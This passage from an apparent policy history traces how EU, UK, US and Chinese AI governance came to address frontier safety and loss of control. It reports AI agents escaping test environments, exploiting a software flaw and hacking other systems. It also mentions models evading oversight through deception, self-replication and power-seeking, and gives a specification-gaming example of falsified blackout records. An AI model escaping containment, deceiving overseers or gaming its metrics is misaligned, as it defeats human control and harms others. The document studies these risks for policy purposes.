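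The Code took its stated aim of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and its wider concern with privacy, discrimination and democracy, from the trustworthy-AI framework. It took its definition of loss of control, its capability levels and its tests for deception from AI safety research and from policies that leading laboratories had already written for themselves. By July 2025 the Commission was using the phrase "loss of control", which the guidelines had avoided. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the Commission's press release on "risks related to loss of control over the model".

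### Enforcement and delay in 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

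The high-risk rules were due to start applying on the same day, but legislators postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delays are 16 months and one year respectively. In the legal text of the Omnibus, the European Union justified the changes partly by a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The technical standards were also late, and without them companies would have had to guess what was enough to comply.

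Because of the delay, the duties that came most directly from the 2019 guidelines, on human oversight, robustness and data, do not yet bind high-risk systems, although the rules for powerful models, which negotiators added in 2023, are already enforceable. A company selling software that rejects benefit claims, for example, can wait until late 2027 to meet the Act's oversight requirements, though data-protection law already gives claimants some rights.

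The first major test may concern loss of control. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models.

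The companies may have a legal defence. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Recital 25 excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. But under recital 114, developers should manage systemic risks "along the entire model's lifecycle", and under recital 115 they should report serious incidents that the "development or use" of a model causes.

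Whether the Act applies could depend largely on whether the models in the tests were already on the market. The Commission could also argue that an agent attacking other people's computers is no longer taking part in a laboratory test. The exclusion leaves the Act's rules on testing in real-world conditions in force, but legislators wrote those rules for planned trials of AI systems, not escapes. Both companies have signed the Code, in which they promised to assess risks before and after release. That promise could count against them if the Act applies to the incidents, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to research that legislators excluded.

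## How the United Kingdom, the United States and China came to frontier safety, 2021 to 2026

In September 2021, the British government stated in its national AI strategy that it took the risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. This was two years before EU negotiators dealt with problems of control in the AI Act. By the end of 2025, Britain, the United States and China had all adopted some frontier-safety policy, though the United States had repealed part of its own. British and American leaders set up new institutes to do the work, while Chinese officials relied mainly on existing bodies and on the word "controllable", which the State Council had used in 2017.

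### A sentence about non-aligned AI

The idea did not come from the government's official advisers on the UK AI Council, a committee of outside experts. The council's *AI Roadmap*, published in January 2021, made 16 recommendations for a national strategy. It called for funding for research, skills and data, as well as planning for "the next 10-50 years" and protecting the public from "over-persuasive hype or misplaced fear". It also suggested a large research programme on "safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI", which the council expected to speed up industry's use of AI.

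The council wrote nothing about general AI, loss of control or catastrophic risk, so the roadmap is at level 1 on the five-level scale. The council could easily have asked about these subjects, because the contributors it thanked include Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist whose 2019 book *Human Compatible* is about keeping control of machines more capable than people.

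The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* appeared eight months later and adopted much of the council's agenda. But its governance chapter ends with a section on "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", which begins with the sentence on non-aligned AI, a reference to value alignment. *UK's new 10-year National AI Strategy released today*, a post on an online forum for effective altruism, a movement that takes extreme risks seriously, soon quoted another passage on the subject. In that passage, ministers conceded that general AI "may seem like a science fiction concept" and put existing systems first, but wanted to steer the technology in a "human-aligned direction".

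The White House had set the same order of priorities in 2016, but the British government set two tasks to address the distant risk. The Office for AI, a joint unit of the business and digital departments, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term safety across government, including whether the civil service had enough technical expertise. Officials were also to work with defence, the security services and leading researchers on how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The strategy is at level 4 because it names the danger and assigns a particular office work on it, though without a budget or deadline.

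### How the sentence got in

Public documents do not name the sentence's author, but the strategy's footnotes suggest where the ideas came from. They cite *Human Compatible* and a 2016 article, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", so at least one drafter knew the literature.

Researchers on extreme risks had also been lobbying. In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a small London think tank, published *Future Proof*, written with the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. It recommended that the government monitor progress in AI, fund safety research and recruit more technical experts. The strategy contains some version of all three. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* praises the think tank's recommendations as costed and ready to act on. Jess Whittlestone, one of that centre's researchers,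 had advised the Office for AI, according to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR announces first two hires beyond the founding team* (2021), which doesn't say when.

Some people in Downing Street were worried too. James Phillips, a former science adviser to the prime minister, recalled that his team often spoke to AI researchers and "grew increasingly concerned". In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) wrote that some researchers were frightened of what they were building and did not know how to control it. He does not connect these conversations with the strategy.

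The overlap with *Future Proof* is the most specific clue, but it isn't conclusive, because the same few researchers were advising several parts of government at once. The evidence is consistent with outside researchers supplying the proposals and sympathetic officials including them, but it doesn't establish that this happened. Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was then head of the Cambridge centre, said in a joint statement that they were "delighted" with the commitment on catastrophic risks, but noted that the government still had to fund it.

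### From a white paper to a summit in eight months

For the next year and a half the two tasks had little visible effect on regulation. In July 2022 the government told regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". Its March 2023 white paper, published four months after ChatGPT's release, called specific rules for foundation models "premature". Tim Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords inquiry, predicted "toothless exhortation". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy from the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the source of both government quotations.

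The policy then changed within about ten weeks. In late March the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause. On 30 May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. All three also met Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, that month. According to Ritchie and colleagues, they discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. Sunak announced a summit in June.

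In the spring, Sunak's government had promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, mainly to secure "sovereign capabilities" and wider use of AI. In June he turned the taskforce towards safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had signed the pause letter, in charge. That month *A New National Purpose*, a report by the former party leaders Blair and Hague, proposed that the government dissolve the AI Council and have the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. Phillips was a lead author.

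So the companies that stood to face new rules helped put those rules on the agenda. Phillips worried that they might end up writing their own regulations. He also thought they preferred to test finished models with partners they chose, which does nothing to slow development. The companies' warnings could still be sincere, and the researchers who had been giving similar warnings since 2014 had no products to protect.

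Officials also found a case for acting that did not depend on when general AI would arrive. In 2016 the White House had set loss of control aside because it thought general AI was decades away, and the Lords had done much the same in 2018. In a paper on future risks written for the summit, the UK Government reasoned that a model's risks depend on what it can do and how people use it, not on whether it matches people across every task. A "frontier" model could therefore be dangerous without being general AI. Ministers who accepted this could act on tests of the models that companies already had.

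In 2019 Boris Johnson mentioned killer robots to the United Nations as a joke. On 26 October 2023 Sunak said at the Royal Society that in the most extreme cases "humanity could lose control of AI completely". He also said companies should not be "marking their own homework", but he declined to legislate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

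The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Some Conservatives objected to inviting China, but Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and Beijing sent a delegation. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models and mentions problems of control in wording that legislators later copied into the AI Act. In a separate agreement, governments and developers agreed to cooperate on testing models, and Yoshua Bengio took charge of an international scientific report on the risks.

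### The institute and its two names

During the summit the British taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, whose mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives two reasons for having a public body do this: developers' own safety research had no common standard, and only a government could run tests that depend on secret knowledge, for example about weapons.

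The institute's £100 million was about eleven times what the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had received in 2018, but the institute could not compel a company to hand over a model. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that his company gave the institute access and that it was "instantly running large-scale tests". This praise comes from a firm that the institute was supposed to examine, though it does show that the arrangement could work with a willing developer.

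The Labour Party promised to go further. Its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, called Sunak an "inaction man", and its 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies with the most powerful models. Labour won in July 2024 but had not introduced a bill by mid-2025. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that it feared losing American investment. Kyle, by then the minister responsible, said that the companies he dealt with spent more on innovation than the entire British state, and advised "a bit of sense of humility".

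In February 2025 Kyle renamed the body the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The announcement came a few days after a summit in Paris where the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the joint statement.

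The institute's work suggests that it has not retreated from loss of control, despite its new name. The subject Kyle ruled out was bias, which belonged to the agenda of trustworthy AI. That July the institute announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute had also had early access to Anthropic's Mythos models, to find weaknesses before anyone used them in critical infrastructure.

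### Burnham's line in the sand

At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the United States, the EU and China. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

His strongest statement followed a warning from the institute. On 29 November its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director wrote to Burnham that there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that current techniques would keep more capable systems safe. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they were especially worried about companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI valued its research agents'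 work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares.

The next day Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it might improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). He called on all countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) presents as a principle for nations to unite behind. He proposed to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use.

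The European Parliament had stated the same principle in 2017, calling it essential that people control intelligent machines "at all times", but it had first deleted its explanation of how people might lose that control. Burnham included such an explanation, and he had a public body with access to the models to support it.

The institute's letter also makes the principle harder to apply. If nobody knows how to ensure that a model behaves as intended, a strict rule that people must always keep control would forbid some systems that companies are already trying to build. The four parts of the proposed compact are less strict. Disclosure and independent checks would help governments notice that they were losing control but would not restore it.

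### American policy before the executive order

In 2021 the main concern in the United States was China. Congress had set up a National Security Commission on AI, led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary. In March 2021 the commissioners warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They wanted export controls, more investment and only cautious regulation.

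Their clearest proposal on control was that the United States should state publicly that only people can authorise a nuclear strike, and ask Russia and China to promise the same. President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on this principle in November 2024. Like Guterres's proposed ban on autonomous weapons, the principle limits only the powers that governments give to machines.

Congress had also asked NIST, the federal standards agency, for guidance on managing the risks of AI. The agency published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, but had begun work on it nearly two years earlier. The framework is voluntary for companies and lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI, including safety, fairness, and security and resilience.

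Two passages in the framework go further than the word "trustworthy" suggests. NIST asked organisations to have ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that performs inconsistently with its intended use, the same wording as President Trump's order of December 2020. It also advised that where "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until somebody can manage the risks. These passages put the framework at level 4. However, NIST set no test for recognising a catastrophic risk before it causes harm, so an engineer might not know when to stop.

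### What happened to the long-term paragraph

The American research plans of 2016 and 2019 had each included a paragraph on long-term safety with four research aims. In the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), published that May, the fourth strategy still has such a paragraph, but officials had rewritten it:

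| | 2016 and 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | a system that rewrites itself away from its designers' goals | "existential risk" from general AI, through "self-modifying AI or other means" |
| Other long-term risks | none in the paragraph | society's dependence on AI; specification gaming |
| Research | self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, stable values | "additional research" |

Specification gaming means that a system meets its numerical target without doing the job. For example, if a power company rewards an AI system for short blackouts, the system might learn to record each blackout late, which would improve the figures without restoring power any sooner.

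The officials therefore named the danger more plainly than before but dropped the specific proposals for dealing with it. The strategy also omits the 2019 request for containment methods that keep pace with AI's abilities, although it includes one for *testing* methods that can scale to larger systems. The plan falls from level 4 to level 3. One could argue for level 4 because a nearby passage on security mentions a need for ways to measure "goal alignment", but that is a single phrase in a list.

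Public comments probably do not explain the change. The Executive Office of the President had asked for them in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, and received more than 60. Most touched on ethics or on safety and security, and many endorsed the earlier plans. The finished text mentions GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so officials were still revising it that spring, when newspapers began covering the risk of human extinction from AI.

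In 2016, the White House asked its subcommittee on machine learning and AI to watch for milestones towards general AI. The plan also shows that the subcommittee still existed in 2023, and that its listed duties still included watching "for the arrival of important technology milestones". The list of duties does not show whether it had reported any.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It was titled "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". The White House had used the same three adjectives in July, when seven companies made voluntary promises about testing and security. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, who led much of the work, told the Associated Press that the president had grown more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue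 AI, though Biden had already been meeting scientists and company heads for months.

The order does not define "trustworthy". It does define the models it was most concerned about, which it calls dual-use foundation models. They include models that could help people make biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, and models that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Their developers had to tell the government about:

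- their plans for training
- who held the finished model, and how they protected it from theft
- the results of safety tests

Biden based these duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry. The order thus required what the White House had only requested in 2016. The order is at level 4. It did not let officials stop a training run, whatever the reports contained.

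Until the government settled on a better definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. As Ritchie and colleagues note, the general limit was above anything that existed at the time. The largest version of Llama 3.1, which was well over the EU's threshold, reached only 38% of the American one. By the same rule of thumb as before, a model with Llama's ratio of data to parameters would have needed about 660 billion parameters and 25 trillion tokens to qualify:

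6 × (6.6 × 10¹¹) × (2.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 10²⁶

A high threshold spared smaller companies and gave officials time to prepare. It also meant the duty would apply only to the next generation of models, and the order ended before those models arrived.

### Repeal, and a centre without "safety" in its name

The 2024 Republican platform called Biden's order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it, saying it hindered innovation. Trump repealed it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. He left in force his own 2020 order on trustworthy AI, including the rule that civilian agencies must be able to deactivate a misbehaving system. He evidently objected more to the duties Biden's order placed on companies, and perhaps to the fact that it was Biden's, than to the idea of trustworthy AI or to off switches.

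The AI Safety Institute, set up under the order, remained after the order ended. Biden's commerce department had announced the institute, which was part of NIST, during the Bletchley summit. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". But the centre kept the job of testing models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and was also given the job of assessing foreign models, especially Chinese ones.

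Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 confirmed this. It also called for DARPA, the military research agency, to work with the centre on making AI systems easier to interpret and control. The stated reason was that armed forces can't rely on systems whose behaviour they can't predict. Research on control would be useful against a model that resists correction even if its sponsors had a different purpose, so some of the work that dropped out of the 2023 plan may have returned as military research.

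Binding duties came instead from California, which passed a law in September 2025 that reused the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model evading its developer's control. In December Trump told the justice department to challenge state AI laws that it considered too burdensome.

At the United Nations in September 2026, hours before Burnham spoke, Trump said he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". According to the Hits Radio report, the White House was wary of any measure that might let Chinese companies catch up. The 2021 commission had the same worry. In late 2026 the federal government had an office testing AI systems for severe dangers, while the president opposed international limits on those systems.

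### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" at the United Nations

While Biden's order was still in force, American diplomats took its wording to the UN. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development, a phrase from the order. More than 120 countries, including China, sponsored the resolution.

Unlike the order, the resolution explains the phrase. It applies the phrase to systems that are, among other things, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive and respectful of human rights. Most of these qualities would have fitted into the EU guidelines of 2019. The resolution also supports human oversight, giving the example of a person reviewing an automated decision, which puts the resolution at level 2. It does not mention the risk of losing control, although most of the governments that had named that risk at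 Bletchley less than five months earlier raised no objection to the text.

The text covers only civilian AI and is about sharing its benefits with poorer countries, so a warning about frontier models might have seemed out of place. Such a warning would also have made consensus among all 193 members harder to reach.

### China from "controllable" to "loss of control"

On 25 September 2021, three days after the British strategy appeared, an expert committee under China's science ministry published ethical norms for AI. One of the six basic norms is to ensure that AI is "controllable and trustworthy". The committee explained that people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction and suspend a system at any time, and that AI must always remain under human control.

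The plan of 2017 left the meaning of "controllable" ambiguous, but in these norms it means that people can stop the machine and does not refer to foreign chips. The norms are at level 2 because the committee did not describe how control might fail. They applied to researchers, companies and users but came with no penalties.

Xi Jinping presented a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It calls for AI that always stays under human control and for "trustworthy" technology that people can review, monitor and trace. China's rules on chatbots, which had taken effect that August, dealt mostly with content, personal data and training material.

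In September 2024, a Chinese technical committee on cybersecurity standards, which works under the direction of the country's internet regulator, issued the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework warns that AI might one day acquire outside resources by itself, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from people. Nick Bostrom had described much the same dangers ten years earlier. The framework's remedies were general, such as emergency controls for systems in important sectors, so level 3 is the more cautious rating.

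A second version followed in September 2025, and it uses "loss of control" (*shikong*) in more than one sense. It makes preventing loss of control a governing principle, with human survival at stake, and proposes emergency cut-offs so that people can stop a system in an extreme situation. That is enough for level 4. But it also uses the phrase for losing control over *knowledge* of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, meaning that an AI system might spread it to terrorists. This could happen even if the system obeyed its instructions perfectly, so simply counting the phrase would conflate two different risks.

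The Chinese drafters put "trustworthy" in the same governing principle as the prevention of loss of control, and an appendix on trustworthy AI lists ultimate human control as a requirement. The EU expert group, by contrast, had defined trustworthy AI and then moved general AI into a footnote. Combining the two subjects may have been easier for the Chinese drafters because they did not have to settle an argument in public between members who cared about one and members who cared about the other.

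It is harder to establish who pushed for the change in China than in Britain. Xi's initiative gave officials a mandate, and the first framework was presented as a way to carry it out. Scientists had also called for limits. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, one of China's most respected computer scientists, met Bengio and others in Beijing and signed a statement against AI systems that copy themselves or seek power without human approval. The framework, published six months later, listed both dangers. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early warnings and emergency responses.

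### Old offices and new ones

| Text | Level | Passage that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Council's roadmap, January 2021 | 1 | research on "safe" AI |
| British strategy, September 2021 | 4 | Office for AI to assess long-term risks |
| Chinese ethical norms, September 2021 | 2 | people may suspend a system at any time |
| NIST framework, January 2023 | 4 | stop work where risks are catastrophic |
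| US research plan, May 2023 | 3 | existential risk, without specific research |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 4 | reports on models that might evade control |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 3 | problems of control, with a general research agenda |
| UN resolution, March 2024 | 2 | human review of automated decisions |
| Chinese framework, September 2024 | 3 | AI might seize control from people |
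| Chinese framework, September 2025 | 4 | emergency cut-offs |

Seven of these ten texts are at level 3 or higher, compared with five of the sixteen from 2016 to 2020. The comparison is biased towards the later period, since several of the ten were included because they deal with frontier models. Even so, four of the seven came from governments or agencies that had never made loss of control or catastrophe central to an earlier text, and six of the seven were published after ChatGPT's release.

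Britain's earlier AI offices played little part in the shift to frontier safety. The Office for AI was responsible for assessing long-term risks, but the institute that tests for them grew out of the prime minister's taskforce. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was renamed and became a unit that helps organisations adopt AI responsibly. A taskforce had no earlier programme to defend and could hire specialists from the leading companies unusually quickly, as the government had done for vaccines during the pandemic.

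The United States placed its new institute in NIST, which already had staff working on measurement and standards. NIST predated Biden's order, and its framework on trustworthy AI was based on an act of Congress, so both remained after the order was repealed. The reporting duties ended with the repeal because they were based only on the order.

China did not build a comparable state laboratory. In February 2025 several universities and research institutes formed an association to represent the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes, but they remained separate and continued their own work. The regulator that supervises chatbots and online content also oversees the committee behind the framework. It has far more power over companies than the British institute, and it had used that power mainly to control the content their systems show people.

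## Did the language of trustworthy AI hold back frontier-safety policy?

By the end of 2023, the EU, which had done most to define trustworthy AI, and Britain, which had based little policy on the phrase, were both making policy on frontier models. The phrase may have slowed the EU down, given it a head start or made no difference. If it slowed the EU down, that would be an example of crowding out, in which one policy idea takes the attention, staff or legal space that another would otherwise have had. Crowding out is hard to observe because its main effect is that something doesn't happen.

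### Constraint, groundwork or neither

Thomas Metzinger came closest to arguing that the language of trustworthy AI held policy back. He complained that ethics debates give legislators a reason to wait, and he had seen the EU expert group cut its passage on long-term risk. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) warned more generally that AI policy would become more rigid as people settled on ways of describing the problem, and that early descriptions could "lock in a range of path-dependencies". They did not accuse the EU guidelines of this, and Charlotte Stix had coordinated the expert group that wrote them. The best version of the argument is that the guidelines encouraged officials to think of AI as a product customers must trust. Officials then wrote a product law, which made no provision for a model that is dangerous before anyone sells it.

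Stix and Maas also gave an argument for the opposite view, writing that existing rules may fit a new problem badly but often provide "second-best tools" that are better than waiting for new ones. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, still uses trust to defend safety rules. In autumn 2026 she answered American objections by arguing that regulation can build the trust that innovation depends on, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, compared the 2019 guidelines, the AI Act and the Code of Practice and found "a gradual evolution rather than a rupture", but they think all this evolution served large technology companies.

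The language may also have had little effect. American officials in 2016 and the House of Lords in 2018 said they set loss of control aside because general AI was far off. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Britain's Labour government delayed its AI bill because it feared losing American investment. Oleart and Flores Moleón point to lobbying, on which technology companies spend more in Brussels than any other industry. They also repeat the view that industry favoured ethics to avoid binding rules. If so, lobbying could have produced both the soft language and the late rules, even if neither caused the other.

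| Evidence | If the language constrained policy | If it helped | If it mattered little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed after ChatGPT | the EU acts later than Britain | the EU acts sooner, or its rules last longer | governments act when forecasts change |
| Wording of frontier rules | product terms that fit loss of control badly | duties taken from the guidelines | the slogan, with content from elsewhere |
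| Staff | few people for frontier models | officials from the older programme | newcomers |

### How quickly governments moved

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. The table counts months from that date.

| Government | Trustworthy-AI framework by then | First move on frontier safety | First binding duties on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | full definition and a draft law | Parliament's position, June 2023 (6 months) | AI Act, August 2025 (32 months) |
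| Britain | OECD principles, no framework of its own | safety taskforce and summit plans, June 2023 (6 months) | none by mid-2025 |
| United States | order for civilian agencies | companies' promises, July 2023 (8 months) | executive order, October 2023 (11 months), repealed January 2025 |
| China | norms for "controllable and trustworthy" AI | framework naming loss of control, September 2024 (21 months) | chatbot rules, August 2023 (8 months), mostly on content |

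The EU and Britain differed most in their use of the phrase "trustworthy AI", but made their first moves in the same month, which is evidence against the phrase having caused a large delay after ChatGPT. The EU took much longer than the United States to bind developers, but a president can sign an order quickly, while the EU needed agreement between a parliament and 27 governments. The EU's slower process also produced more durable rules. The best evidence that the trustworthy-AI programme helped is probably that the bill that grew out of it was already before the European Parliament, so members could add duties for models to it, while British ministers would have had to start a new bill.

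The EU's record looks worse in the period before ChatGPT. For 19 months after April 2021, its draft law had no separate duties for general-purpose models, and in November 2021 the Slovenian Council presidency proposed adding none. Britain had named "non-aligned" general AI as a risk that September, but it did little about that risk until 2023. And in 2019 American officials had kept their paragraph on long-term safety while giving "trustworthy" a more prominent place, so a government could use the word and still write about loss of control.

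### Product law as the narrower constraint

The draft AI Act had trouble with language models because it classified systems by their intended purpose, as *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) also describes. The expert group's seven requirements had no such test and applied to AI systems in general. According to *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023), the EU took its tools from conventional law on product safety, liability and cybersecurity. The legal form that caused the trouble was therefore older than the phrase "trustworthy AI".

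The language of trust fits well with product-safety law. The same analysis describes the aim of EU legislation as building trust among producers and users, partly so that more of them adopt AI. An official with that aim would naturally turn to the kind of law that lets people buy an appliance without checking its wiring. But the Commission had regulated products this way for decades and might well have regulated AI the same way under a different slogan.

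The Act still contained some product-law concepts after the 2023 negotiations. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes its definition of systemic risk, which covers harm to public safety and "society as a whole". The definition requires that the harm can spread "across the value chain", from a model's developer to the businesses that build on it. A model that copied itself to another computer could cause harm without any business building on it.

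The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) reproduces, leaves out models "used before release on the market for research, development and prototyping activities". This matters because models can escape during tests. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment, exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Someone drafting a law mainly to prevent loss of control would probably not have left it unclear whether the law covers testing. But the exclusion also spares university researchers from rules meant for companies, so legislators had a reason for it unrelated to trust.

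### What frontier rules took from the guidelines

Deoda and Natani, in *Tracing the Moving Target*, collected more than 500 EU documents from January 2018 to April 2025 that contained at least one of 15 phrases about AI. "Trustworthy AI" appeared in 149 of them, more than any other phrase, and most often in 2021. "Safe AI" appeared every year from 2019, but rarely.

"Safe AI" did not become rarer as "trustworthy AI" spread, as a simple theory of crowding out would predict it should. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because "safe AI" can also refer to the reliability of ordinary products such as lawnmowers. Deoda and Natani did not search for "loss of control" or "systemic risk", so their figures don't show whether either term became more or less common. "Trustworthy AI" was much more common in reports and opinions than in law that courts could apply. Only about 15–20% of the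 documents the study found mentioning it were legal acts, a category that included some proposals.

Oleart and Flores Moleón's comparison of the guidelines, the Act and the Code is more useful for the content of frontier rules. They coded the three texts on eight points, such as who is responsible and what future the text presents as desirable. The guidelines described trustworthiness as "a continuous process" involving developers, citizens and regulators. The Code also requires repeated assessment, but mostly through developers' own reports and tests, supervised by the AI Office. Oleart and Flores Moleón regret that the guidelines' concern for the environment and public participation largely disappeared between the guidelines and the Code.

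Their claim of continuity is convincing for the general approach, in which developers assess risks throughout a system's life and document the results, but less convincing for the risks themselves. None of their eight points concerns human control over models, which is where the Code differs most from the guidelines. The Code's definition of loss of control and its tests for deception came from safety research and company policies. Even continuous assessment could have come from those policies, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the Code took it from the guidelines.

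The Commission now uses the language of trustworthy AI alongside that of loss of control. When it presented its enforcement team in July 2026, it listed "loss of control" among the systemic risks that its rules cover, and Virkkunen spoke of AI that people and businesses "can understand and trust" (*EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect*, 2026). This is no stronger evidence that the language of trustworthy AI helped frontier-safety policy than that it mattered little, because a commissioner can attach a familiar slogan to almost any rule.

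### Staff, money and parliamentary attention

The Commission set up its AI Office on 24 January 2024, according to the OECD. Before enforcement began, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Stan puts the staff of the unit that evaluates models at 36. The counts may differ because of vacancies or because they include different people.

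Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance have 71 people together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027. On either count, the safety unit has about half of these staff, so the older agenda has not left frontier safety with only a token team. The team may still be too small. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

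Most of the early specialists whose backgrounds are known came from outside the trustworthy-AI programme. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* names Jan Brauner, from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, as the safety unit's first member. Simon Möller joined from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from Britain's AI Security Institute. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former head of the Cambridge centre on existential risk, now chairs the Act's scientific panel. Stix, by contrast, went from coordinating the expert group to researching loss of control outside government. These are too few people to establish a pattern, but their careers give little support to the idea that the older programme supplied the officials for frontier safety.

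The order of enforcement also counts against the idea that the language of trustworthy AI crowded out frontier-safety policy. The EU postponed its high-risk rules, which draw most on the 2019 guidelines, but not its rules for powerful models. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

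Budgets are harder to compare. Britain gave its safety institute £100 million, but the AI Office's staff figures do not show how much the EU spends on loss of control. Parliamentary attention is the least well documented. Virkkunen was answering a Polish member, Piotr Müller, who had asked whether the EU had enough technical staff to deal with advanced models after news about Anthropic's Mythos. His question shows that the subject had reached Parliament, but testing for crowding out would require counting such questions before and after 2019, separately from questions about AI in general.

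### The opposite complaint

Many people have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In 2016 Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted in Baum 2016). In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* disputes that editorial. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) was relieved that the AI Act did not include a remark about extinction by Ursula von der Leyen. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords also said that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

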